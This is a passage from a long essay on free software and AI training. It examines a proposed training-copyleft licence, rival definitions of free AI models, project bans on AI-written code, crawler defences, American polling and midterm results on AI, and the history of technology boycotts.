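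The original post's author replied that the companies clearly didn't have everything they needed, because Anthropic's crawler alone was sending over three million requests a day to the author's small websites. Hong admitted overstating the point but thought the traffic showed that the companies could get the material anyway. The figure suggests that the companies want fresh human work, but it doesn't show that losing the code of one developer, or even a thousand, would make a model noticeably worse.

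Hong's examples of open projects are also weak, since they include Llama, a family of Meta models whose licence restricts who may use them and how. Meta has plenty of other data, so the argument works better for universities and volunteers.

### Training copyleft, clause by clause

The first of the five main terms in Hong's proposed licence explicitly permits training, which keeps the licence within the free software tradition. In *Is it free software?* on LWN, NYKevin (2026) explained that a blanket ban on training would violate the freedoms to study and modify a program, since it would stop someone from training a small model on that program alone and sharing the results on the same terms.

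Anyone who trained a model on the code would then have to release the weights under a compatible copyleft licence. Hong compares this to the GPL's requirement to supply source code with a program. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can read and edit source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. People can run a model from its weights and adjust it with further training, but they need the training data to find out why it behaves as it does or to rebuild it without some of its sources.

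Another clause requires developers to document that data but does not require them to publish it. A company could therefore comply with the licence and still leave users unable to recreate the model. Hong later accepted that the proposal should have been clearer about this.

The obligations would also apply to fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model a little further. Without this clause, a company could adjust a free model slightly and sell the result as its own. The last term follows the AGPL in treating access over the internet as distribution. This is essential because most people use commercial models on the company's servers and never receive a copy.

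Hong sees the proposal as the next step in a history of companies finding gaps in copyleft and the movement closing them with new licences. But the earlier licences all attached their conditions to acts that needed the copyright holder's permission, such as distributing or modifying a program. If training needs no permission, rewording the licence won't close this gap.

### Proof, mixed data and fair use

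A programmer would first have to show that a company had trained on the code. Hong suggests a combination of documentation, statistical analysis and community vigilance, and compares the difficulty to proving that a closed program contains GPL code. But a closed program does contain the code it copied, while most training examples leave no recognisable passage in a model. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues tested statistical methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. In most cases, the methods barely did better than guessing. A lawsuit that forced the company to hand over its records would be more likely to succeed, but programmers would need enough evidence to start one.

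Mixed training data raises a harder problem. A large model may learn from Linux, which is under GPLv2, from programs under GPLv3, and from novels whose authors have granted no licence at all. The copyleft terms of the two GPL versions conflict, and the model's developer has no right to release the novelists' work as free software. Hong expects people to work out the details, as they did for programs that combine GPL code with other code. But if a programmer objects to the use of a library, the company can write a replacement. Removing one program's influence from a model's weights is harder, and the company may have to train the model again.

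Companies would probably avoid that risk by leaving code under the new licence out of their training data. Google's engineers already avoid AGPL code. A training copyleft that only a few projects adopted would work as an opt-out. That might satisfy the concerns in *On FLOSS and training LLMs*, but it would not free any models.

The condition also binds US developers only if training is not fair use, as do the conditions in a Creative Commons licence. The rulings of June 2025 suggest that training is fair use, although one of the judges expected authors with better evidence to win. Free software authors also lack the piracy claim that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, because they offer their code to everyone.

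Programmers could try to bind AI developers by contract instead, for example by making people accept terms before downloading the code. NYKevin notes that free software communities have historically tried to avoid such agreements. A contract also binds only the people who accept it, so a company could get the code from someone else's copy. Judges may also decide that US copyright law overrides a contract that forbids what fair use allows.

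European law gives programmers a better chance to set conditions on AI training, because copyright owners there can opt out of commercial text and data mining. A programmer could opt out and then give permission only to developers who release their weights. This might work even if US judges side with the AI companies, though programmers could not opt out of the European exception for scientific research.

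Even a programmer who wins in court may not get a free model. Judges in copyright cases usually award money or order the defendant to stop infringing, and rarely order a company to publish its work. A company that lost could pay damages, retrain without the code and keep its new weights secret.

Hong replies to such objections that nobody enforces the GPL perfectly either, yet it changed how companies behave. That is fair, but the GPL offered companies useful software in return for obeying it. A training copyleft gives them a reason to obey only if they need the code badly enough and can't lawfully use it without the licence.

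### What would make a model free

The movement's main organisations don't agree on what a free model is. They differ mostly about training data.

The Free Software Foundation has the strictest position. FOSS Force quotes its view that a machine learning application isn't free unless all its training data is. In slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference in Brussels, the foundation added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. It accepts that there may be good moral reasons to withhold some training data, such as medical records. It would still call an application trained on that data nonfree, but thinks using one could be excusable for work that is vital to society.

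In March 2026 the foundation applied this standard to Anthropic, whose training data had included a biography of Richard Stallman to which the foundation holds a copyright. The foundation's statement was hypothetical, though Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* made a lawsuit sound imminent. If the foundation took part in such a case and won, it would ask for "user freedom as compensation", according to the statement as quoted in Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*. That would mean giving every user the complete training data, weights, settings and source code.

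The Software Freedom Conservancy described an ideal coding model in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024). Its developers would publish all the training data under free licences, and the model would warn users when it repeated existing code. People would use it only to write free software. A licence with that last condition would break the free software movement's rule against restricting use, but the Conservancy said its statement was an aspiration, not a definition.

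The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires developers to release the code, the weights and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If developers can't share some of that data, they only have to describe it.

| Proposal | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
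| Free Software Foundation | Free | All of it free and available to users |
| Software Freedom Conservancy's ideal | Free | All of it identified, public and under free licences |
| Open Source Initiative | Open | A detailed description, but not necessarily the data |
| Hong's training copyleft | Under a copyleft licence | A record of what the developer used |

Before the Open Source Initiative settled its definition, one participant in its *Training data access* discussion argued that a stricter rule would leave few open models except "toy examples". Another participant, in *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, thought a weaker rule would let people launder copyleft code. Models memorise some of their training data, so someone could train one on the Linux kernel, release the weights under a permissive licence and in effect distribute the kernel without the conditions of its original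 licence. The writer asked whether compressing most of a program's files would entitle anyone to change its licence.

Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues tested the claim that models trained only on free data would be toys in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two models on it. The models performed about as well as models of the same size from Meta's first two generations of Llama. They were much better than toys, and useful to a programmer who insists on free training data, but they were small and some two years behind the best models.

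The Free Software Foundation has also kept its old rule that free software licences must not restrict how people use the software. In April 2026 it said that "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid harmful uses such as certain kinds of surveillance, are nonfree and unethical. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it complained that these licences don't require developers to supply what users need to control their own computing.

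### Rules on AI-written code

Projects can decide which contributions to accept without waiting for a judge, and many have done so.

| Project | What it does | Rule on AI-written contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Operating system | Banned since April 2024, over copyright, quality and ethics |
| NetBSD | Operating system | Presumed legally tainted since May 2024; needs written approval |
| QEMU | Emulator | Declined since June 2025, because contributors can't certify where the code came from |
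| Fedora | Operating system | Allowed since October 2025 if a person discloses the help and takes responsibility |
| Linux | Kernel | Allowed if a person discloses the help and takes responsibility |
| Codeberg | Code hosting | Projects consisting mostly of AI-written code banned since July 2026 |
| SourceHut | Code hosting | Banned for new projects since September 2026, with exceptions |

Free software projects' rules against generative AI protect the projects more than they punish AI companies. NetBSD's developers fear that AI-generated code will bring someone else's copyleft code into a system with permissive licences. Debian's developers were still debating a resolution on the subject in February 2026. In *Forbidding generative AI and LLMs on Pepper&Carrot*, the artist Revoy explained that he had added a ban to his free comic's code of conduct after many software projects did the same.

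Codeberg, a non-profit association that offers an alternative to GitHub, put its ban to a vote. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported that members approved it by 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions and a turnout of about half. A second motion committed the association never to train models on its users' code. Codeberg complained that single developers with almost no users were consuming as much storage and testing time as large community projects. It also said that a type of drive it once bought for €700 now cost €3,700, and attributed the increase to demand from AI companies. It promised not to scan for AI code and to tolerate small experiments.

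SourceHut's ban is broader. It covers AI-written messages and software with generative AI features, although users may still have a model review code that they write themselves. The company admits that AI finds real security bugs. It says its reasons, which include a complaint about licences, are mainly political and ethical. It writes at greatest length about the climate, then about low-paid workers, surveillance and the concentration of wealth. The programmers Gabriella Coleman studied twenty years earlier resisted attaching such causes to free software.

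Both hosts depend mostly on contributors' honesty because neither can reliably identify AI-written code. Codeberg says people are already accusing contributors of using AI when they did their own work. The programmer Ronacher argues that if the real problem is spam and wasted resources, Codeberg should write rules about those. He also thinks free software developers could use AI to take power back from large companies. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026), an environmentalist and open source developer, accepts most of SourceHut's charges but thinks refusal won't work, because people can't "boycott it out of existence".

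The Software Freedom Conservancy tried to keep both opponents and users of AI in the movement. In November 2025 it convened a committee of staff and volunteers who had concluded that bans alone were no longer a good strategy. The committee's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, published in June 2026, puts support for people who reject AI first and calls employers' orders to use it "unconscionable". But it also tells projects not to shun people who use AI, and tells contributors to disclose which model they used and how.

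More controversially, the Conservancy accepts proprietary AI as a "strategic compromise" when it greatly speeds up work on free software, noting that free software developers have used proprietary tools for decades. It also advises people to put AI-assisted code under copyleft while the law is unsettled, and warns them not to assume that AI makes copyleft worthless. The developer who blogs as liw replied that washing away copyright is clearly wrong, even though the law may be unclear.

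### How well withdrawal works

Website owners usually use a file called robots.txt to ask each crawler to stay off certain pages. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined about 14,000 web domains that AI developers use for training. Within a year, the owners had fully restricted about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4. The study did not measure whether companies complied with these restrictions.

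Crawlers can ignore the instructions in a website's robots.txt file. Taein Kim and colleagues changed these instructions on their university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), they reported that bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and that some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The results come from one institution, and bots that hide their identity are harder to study.

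Such requests may therefore stop the best-behaved crawlers first. By early 2026 Nieman Lab had counted 241 news sites that barred at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, and some publishers said they feared AI companies would take their articles from the archive. Most of the sites belonged to one company, so the number of publishers that had made this decision was much smaller. Historians may lose the pages those publishers keep out of the archive, even if AI companies already have them.

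Stronger defences examine or challenge each visitor. Many free software sites adopted Anubis, a program that makes a browser solve a small puzzle before it can load a page. One visitor hardly notices the work, but it adds up for a crawler that requests millions of pages. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, reported that only 3 per cent of 81,000 requests passed during one early test. Some of the rest may have come from people with old devices or with scripts turned off. Codeberg admits that its own defences block or limit legitimate users and take up time its staff would rather spend on improvements.

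Artists have tried to protect the images themselves. Glaze, from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes slight changes to a picture that are meant to stop a model from imitating the artist's style. Its developers reported in 2023 that it succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time under normal conditions. But Robert Hönig and colleagues found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that people with modest skills could get around Glaze and two similar tools. Artists also can't add better protection to copies that someone has already downloaded, while people trying to defeat it can wait for better methods. These tools may deter a casual imitator, but they aren't reliable protection against a determined one.

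### New locks from opponents of locks

Some free software campaigners now install technical restrictions, which the movement spent years fighting. SourceHut's founder, DeVault (2025), proposed terms that let crawlers collect the site's public data for search engines, open-access research and archives, but not for profit or to train models, restrictions that would make a software licence nonfree.

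Limiting access to a server is different from locking a product, though. TiVo's lock stopped people from changing machines they had bought. SourceHut is limiting access to a server it pays for, and anyone who gets a program from it still has every freedom in the program's licence, including the freedom to train a model. Codeberg similarly says that anyone may download a project's code in the normal way, but it objects to crawlers that request every version of every page. Its objection is about the cost of running a website, and free software never required anyone to provide unlimited bandwidth.

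The distinction works less well when a defence runs on the visitor's computer. In July 2025 the Free Software Foundation, whose own sites were struggling with crawlers, refused to use Anubis. The program is free software, but the foundation objected that it makes computers do calculations that visitors never asked for, and compared this to malware. Glaze is further from the movement's principles, because its developers keep the source code secret so that people can't study how to defeat it. They also had to replace part of an early version because it used copyleft code without following the licence.

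In the LWN thread that cypherpunks2 joined, a reader called bluca argued that free software supporters should be celebrating, because European law now let anyone train a model on public data and information was "a bit more free". Another reader, pizza, replied that this was easy to say "when you're not the one stuck with the hosting bill".

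## Surveys and elections: who opposes AI

The 358 Codeberg members who voted to ban AI-written projects all cared enough about free software to join an association. In polls, which cover a much wider range of people, about half of Republicans worry about AI, much like Democrats, so the results don't support the idea that opposition to AI belongs to the left. But Democrats have become more hostile to AI companies, and the two parties' supporters disagree about what the government should do.

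Nearly half of American adults are Democrats or lean that way, so party is only a rough guide to what the left thinks.

### Concern and dislike

The Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned in June 2026 and only 9 per cent were more excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38 to 52 per cent between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while ChatGPT was becoming famous. That jump was nearly all of the increase since 2021, and the share has hardly changed since 2023.

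Over the same period the gap between the parties closed. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in June 2025. Among Republicans it fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in every earlier survey.

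Young people's views have changed even more. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2026. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 per cent after 2023. Young Americans tend to lean Democratic, so the trends by age and by party may partly be the same trend.

Dislike of AI is also common, though people can be concerned about AI without disliking it. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, reported by Fortune (2026), 46 per cent of voters viewed AI negatively and 26 per cent positively. Voters viewed the Democratic Party slightly less favourably than AI.

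Democrats and Republicans have quickly diverged in their views of AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the two parties rated these companies similarly in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had turned sharply against them while Republicans had come to view them more favourably. Pew found a smaller gap when it surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans lacked confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, there had been no meaningful difference between the parties.

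Much of this may be a reaction to Donald Trump. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Trump took office during that period, and his administration favoured the industry. If that explains the change, some Democrats may become less hostile to AI companies under a president of their own party.

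Americans are also unusually worried about AI. Tech Brew (2025) cites an international Pew survey in which 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. These totals don't show whether the worried people in other countries are on the left.

### Who uses AI

Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to use chatbots, at 50 and 49 per cent in Pew's February survey. Use varies far more by age and income. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The share is also two-thirds among people with high incomes, but 41 per cent among those with low incomes. Adults under 30 are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society, so many of them evidently use chatbots despite distrusting AI.

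In a March poll by YouGov (2026) for *The Economist*, 71 per cent of people who called themselves very liberal said they had used AI at least once, compared with 61 per cent of the very conservative. But only 18 per cent of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28 per cent of the very conservative. One possible explanation is that some left-leaning people tried AI and then rejected it, but they may also have different jobs or be less willing to admit to using it. College graduates were also more likely to have used AI than other adults, at 73 per cent compared with 60 per cent.

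Not using chatbots is weak evidence of boycotting AI. Pew offered people who never use chatbots five possible reasons: lack of interest, privacy, inaccuracy, not knowing how, and fear of being judged. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason. None of the options mentioned jobs, the environment or artists' work, so the results can't show how many people refuse AI on principle.

### Regulation, a slowdown or a halt

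The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) puts the share who think so at 64 per cent overall, 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. The gap between the parties is much wider than the one Pew found when it asked about concern. A Republican can worry about AI and still want the United States to develop it quickly, particularly to stay ahead of China.

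Most people in both parties want AI regulation. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver from rural Minnesota described his fear of self-driving lorries on the motorway day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with other countries.

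Agreeing that workers deserve protection is easy, so questions about particular rules are a better test. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about a formal government review of AI models before release. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans supported it, according to the Star-Telegram. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which people considered the argument that regulation might harm innovation. Many found it persuasive, but majorities in both parties still backed all five proposals that Congress was considering.

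Support for regulating AI looks weaker when a question mentions a serious drawback. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with little regulation or to impose strict rules that might let China take the lead. Forty-three per cent said light regulation was riskier and 33 per cent said strict rules were. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see light regulation as the bigger risk.

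| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Expect AI to harm society over 20 years, February 2026 | 43% | 37% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use a chatbot, February 2026 | 50% | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| See light regulation as the bigger risk, March 2026 | 42% | 48% | Napolitan News Service |
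| Support review before release, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
| Think AI is developing too fast, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |

Far fewer politicians have called for a halt. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. In a later poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by the progressive firm Data for Progress, 68 per cent supported his bill, according to Common Dreams.

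That result appears to conflict with CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which concluded from a poll the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The wording probably explains the difference. Sanders's pause would last only until a new regulator had set safety rules, and the ban would cover systems that could resist being shut down. Someone who just wanted AI companies to slow down could agree to both.

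Leading Democrats have been more cautious than these voters. Just before Sanders announced the bill, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that the party's likely presidential candidates were avoiding the subject. Meanwhile Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres.

### Artists, authors and programmers

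Creative workers have more specific complaints than the general public. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members and received 787 replies. Twenty-six per cent of the illustrators and 36 per cent of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. About a fifth of all respondents had used it in their own work. In a 2023 Authors Guild survey, about 90 per cent of writers thought authors should be paid when companies train AI on their books.

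Members chose whether to answer these surveys, and those who had lost work had a stronger reason to reply. The organisations also campaign on the subject. The results are good evidence that many creators are angry about AI training without payment, but they aren't a reliable figure for all writers and artists. The same applies to Mel Stanfill's survey of fan creators, although its respondents had less money at stake.

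Programmers are much keener to use AI. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 of them in 2025. Eighty-four per cent were using AI tools in their work or planned to, but 46 per cent distrusted the tools' accuracy, while 33 per cent trusted it. The free software projects that ban AI-written code are therefore unusual among programmers, even if many other programmers share their doubts about its quality.

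These surveys of creators and programmers come closest to the dispute over copyright, but they can't show whether anyone reversed their position. An illustrator who wants payment in 2026 for the use of their work in AI training may have downloaded music in 2003, or may have been furious with people who did. To measure what share of the left changed sides, a pollster would need to have asked the same people about copyright before 2022 and about AI training afterwards. Asking people today about both AI training and piracy would at least show how many hold the combination of views that puzzled cypherpunks2.

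### Opposition from the right

Conservative opponents of AI have had considerable influence in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, helped defeat the ban partly because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Tech Brew describes a growing conflict between Republican populists and the party's allies in Silicon Valley.

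Some of these populists also defend copyright. At a Senate hearing that month, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley accused AI companies of "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal then introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training on their copyrighted work without consent. Many socialists would support that bill, but they would have to reconcile it with the left's history of opposing copyright, which Hawley did not share.

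Parents' fears are even more bipartisan. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 93 per cent of voters, and 95 per cent of Republicans, worried about children seeing sexualised AI content. Hardly anyone would tell a pollster that they didn't mind this, so the figure is a poor guide to how much regulation people want. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found that 90 per cent of Americans wanted Congress to put children's safety before the growth of the technology industry. The left-leaning group Demand Progress cited this result approvingly in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025).

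Religious critics are harder to place politically. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders who supported Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, urged him to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously while keeping the United States ahead. The same month, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution. Leo XIV saw AI as a new challenge to human dignity and labour, a concern many trade unionists share.

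Left and right agree most in their distrust of the companies. In another Demand Progress poll, of 2,257 likely voters, 81 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, Common Dreams reported. But the two sides disagree about who should decide how the military uses AI. When Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Democrats told YouGov by 64 to 10 per cent that AI companies should be able to set such limits, while Republicans preferred, by 47 to 24 per cent, to let the military decide.

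### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 after many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had tough positions on data centres in their platforms. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after running ads that called his opponent "the face of data centers", and Annie Andrews defeated a South Carolina senator she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Neither nickname concerned artists' rights, and Andrews accused the incumbent of caring more about Trump's data centre than about the cost of living.

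Writers with very different politics thought the issue had been important in the 2026 midterms. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, published by the left-wing site The Intercept, Mansoor (2026) saw a revolt against "tech oligarchs". Talking Points Memo ran the headline *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), and the libertarian magazine Reason ran *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, added that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

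The evidence that voters cared about AI depends heavily on how pollsters asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). His figure leaves out voters who cared about AI but cared more about prices, because he asked what drove their vote.

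*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much question wording affects poll results. In a survey funded by OpenAI, the polling firm TrueDot.ai randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 per cent said data centres had influenced their vote. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but because the split was random, the 24-point gap is hard to attribute to anything except the questions.

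Lundry concludes that the election was mainly about the cost of living, and that data centres were a visible part of that cost which people could vote against. In NBC's exit poll, about nine in ten voters named government corruption and the cost of living as important factors. People who vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills may still use ChatGPT every day. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills and 15 per cent chose harm from AI.

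Results for individual candidates don't show whether voters rejected AI either. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had favoured the industry. But Republicans in Congress generally supported data centres and Democrats generally didn't, so many supporters of AI would lose in a bad year for Republicans, whatever voters thought about AI. A fairer test would compare Republicans who favoured the industry with more sceptical Republicans in similar districts.

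The elections give much better evidence that opposition to data centres crosses party lines. In the CBS exit poll, 87 per cent of Democrats, 78 per cent of independents and 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community, and the side favouring restrictions won almost every local ballot measure that day. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) noted that most Republicans who objected still voted Republican.

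## Boycotts of technology companies and publishers

Many people denounce a company but keep buying from it. Boycott organizers ask them to stop. A boycott can work by reducing sales, but the bad publicity can also worry a company's investors and staff even if sales hold up. People who join a boycott may go on to do other things for the cause, and they may give a substitute the users and volunteers it needs to survive.

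### How often companies give in

Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, has done much of the research into which boycotts succeed. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examines 133 American boycotts reported by at least one of five national newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Citing earlier research, King wrote that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession.

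The share for all boycotts is probably lower, because most never reach a national newspaper. A concession can also be small. In 2001 Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson had criticised as racist, and said it would raise its spending with minority businesses by 35 per cent. An AI company that agreed to stop training on books would be giving up much more than a carmaker that withdraws one advertisement.

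King also used the movement of the whole market to predict the share prices of 177 targets on the day activists announced the boycott and the day after. On average, the actual price was 0.46 per cent below the prediction. Protests and famous supporters made no measurable difference to this first reaction.

They did attract more press coverage, which seems to matter more. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when newspapers covered a boycott heavily, especially if the company's reputation had already declined. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King said media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying.

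Organisations with thousands of members got more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as informal groups. Celebrity support raised coverage almost fourfold. Newspapers also wrote far more about boycotts of companies that *Fortune* ranked as most admired, although investors were slower to desert those companies.

Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary from King's own university, said that a target's shares fell by an average of 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. In the article itself, the price fell only after repeated coverage. When a boycott had received an average amount of earlier coverage, another day of reports was associated with a slight rise in the share price. Even where the price fell, a serious scandal could have caused both the coverage and the fall.

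Companies can also answer a boycott without conceding anything. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that the targets then publicised their good works more, particularly when the boycott drew a lot of attention. After Christian activists boycotted Burger King over the television programmes it sponsored, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values.

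The evidence on whether boycotts reduce sales is mixed. Americans boycotted French wine in 2003 because France opposed the Iraq war. Institutional Investor reported that the economists Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie found a 26 per cent drop in sales at the boycott's peak. Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues later argued instead that French wine had already been becoming less popular in America and that the boycott made no difference. When the head of Goya, a food company, praised Donald Trump in 2020, supporters bought more of its products while opponents boycotted them. ThePrint described a study that found a large but brief increase in sales, and only a small, temporary effect from the boycott in strongly Democratic counties.

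Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* summarises research on a much larger set of companies. On average, shoppers did not punish companies for bad news about their social or environmental conduct, partly because customers disagreed about what counted as bad. One exception was Bud Light, whose American sales ran about a quarter below the previous year's for months in 2023 after conservatives objected to its work with a transgender influencer, but beer drinkers could easily switch to another brand.

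These studies also give no reason to consider boycotts a left-wing method. Religious grievances were the most common cause in King's sample, at 23 per cent, and many of those boycotts came from the religious right. Labour issues accounted for 10 per cent.

### Apple, Amazon and the GIF

In 1988 Apple sued Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard, claiming that their software copied the look of the Macintosh, including its overlapping windows. Richard Stallman's Free Software Foundation wanted Apple to stop claiming ownership of how an interface looked and worked, so it asked people not to buy Apple's computers and stopped supporting them in GNU programs. The League for Programming Freedom, which Stallman helped start, handed out badges that read "Keep Your Lawyers Off My Computer".

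Nobody knows how many people took part, though buyers had plenty of other computers to choose from. Apple didn't give in, but it lost in court. The judge found that Apple had already licensed most of the disputed features to Microsoft and that copyright didn't protect most of the rest. An appeals court agreed in 1994, and the foundation ended its boycott the next year, after the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. Apple was losing market share by then, probably mainly because of cheap Windows machines, since few of their buyers had heard of the boycott. The boycott probably did more to recruit programmers to the campaign against software patents than to change Apple.

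The Amazon boycott concerned one of those patents, which covered buying something with a single click, using an address and payment details the shop had already stored. Amazon sued its rival Barnes & Noble in October 1999, less than a month after getting the patent, and a judge soon ordered Barnes & Noble to stop offering one-click checkout. Stallman asked people to shop elsewhere until Amazon stopped using such patents against other websites.

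Customers could easily switch bookshops, but no good count exists of how many did. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, wrote a separate open letter that drew about 10,000 signatures. In March 2000 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, replied that software patents should last only three to five years, but Amazon kept its own. Amazon's annual sales rose from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $3.9 billion in 2002.

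An appeals court lifted the order against Barnes & Noble in 2001, and Amazon and Barnes & Noble settled the following year on secret terms. The Free Software Foundation ended its boycott in September 2002, noting that Amazon hadn't attacked anyone else. Amazon may have held back because it feared more bad publicity, or because the appeals court had found serious reasons to doubt that the patent was valid.

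The GIF campaign did better because programmers built a replacement. GIF was the most popular format for pictures on the early web, but it used a compression method that the computer company Unisys had patented. At the end of 1994, Unisys and the online service CompuServe announced that developers would need a licence for software that handled GIFs. Within days, programmers began designing a free format, PNG, which the web's main standards body endorsed in October 1996. After Unisys started asking some website owners for $5,000, campaigners declared 5 November 1999 "Burn All GIFs Day" and urged people to convert their pictures.

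PNG took years to catch on because popular browsers displayed some PNG images badly and the format couldn't do animation. It overtook GIF on websites only around 2013, ten years after the American patent expired, and by then people had better technical reasons to choose it. But PNG gave the programmers a format that nobody could charge for, without requiring Unisys to agree to anything.

### GoDaddy, Elsevier and GitHub

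GoDaddy, which registers website addresses, supported the Stop Online Piracy Act in 2011. On 22 December, Reddit users proposed that its customers move to other companies on 29 December. GoDaddy dropped its support for the bill on 23 December, before most of the boycotters had time to leave. Competitors offered discounts to people who switched. GoDaddy probably lost tens of thousands of addresses that week, out of around 50 million.

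The boycott succeeded quickly. The threat to leave is the obvious reason, but the demand was also easy to meet, since GoDaddy earned nothing from supporting the bill and its support angered the people who run websites. The blackout that helped defeat the bill came almost a month later.

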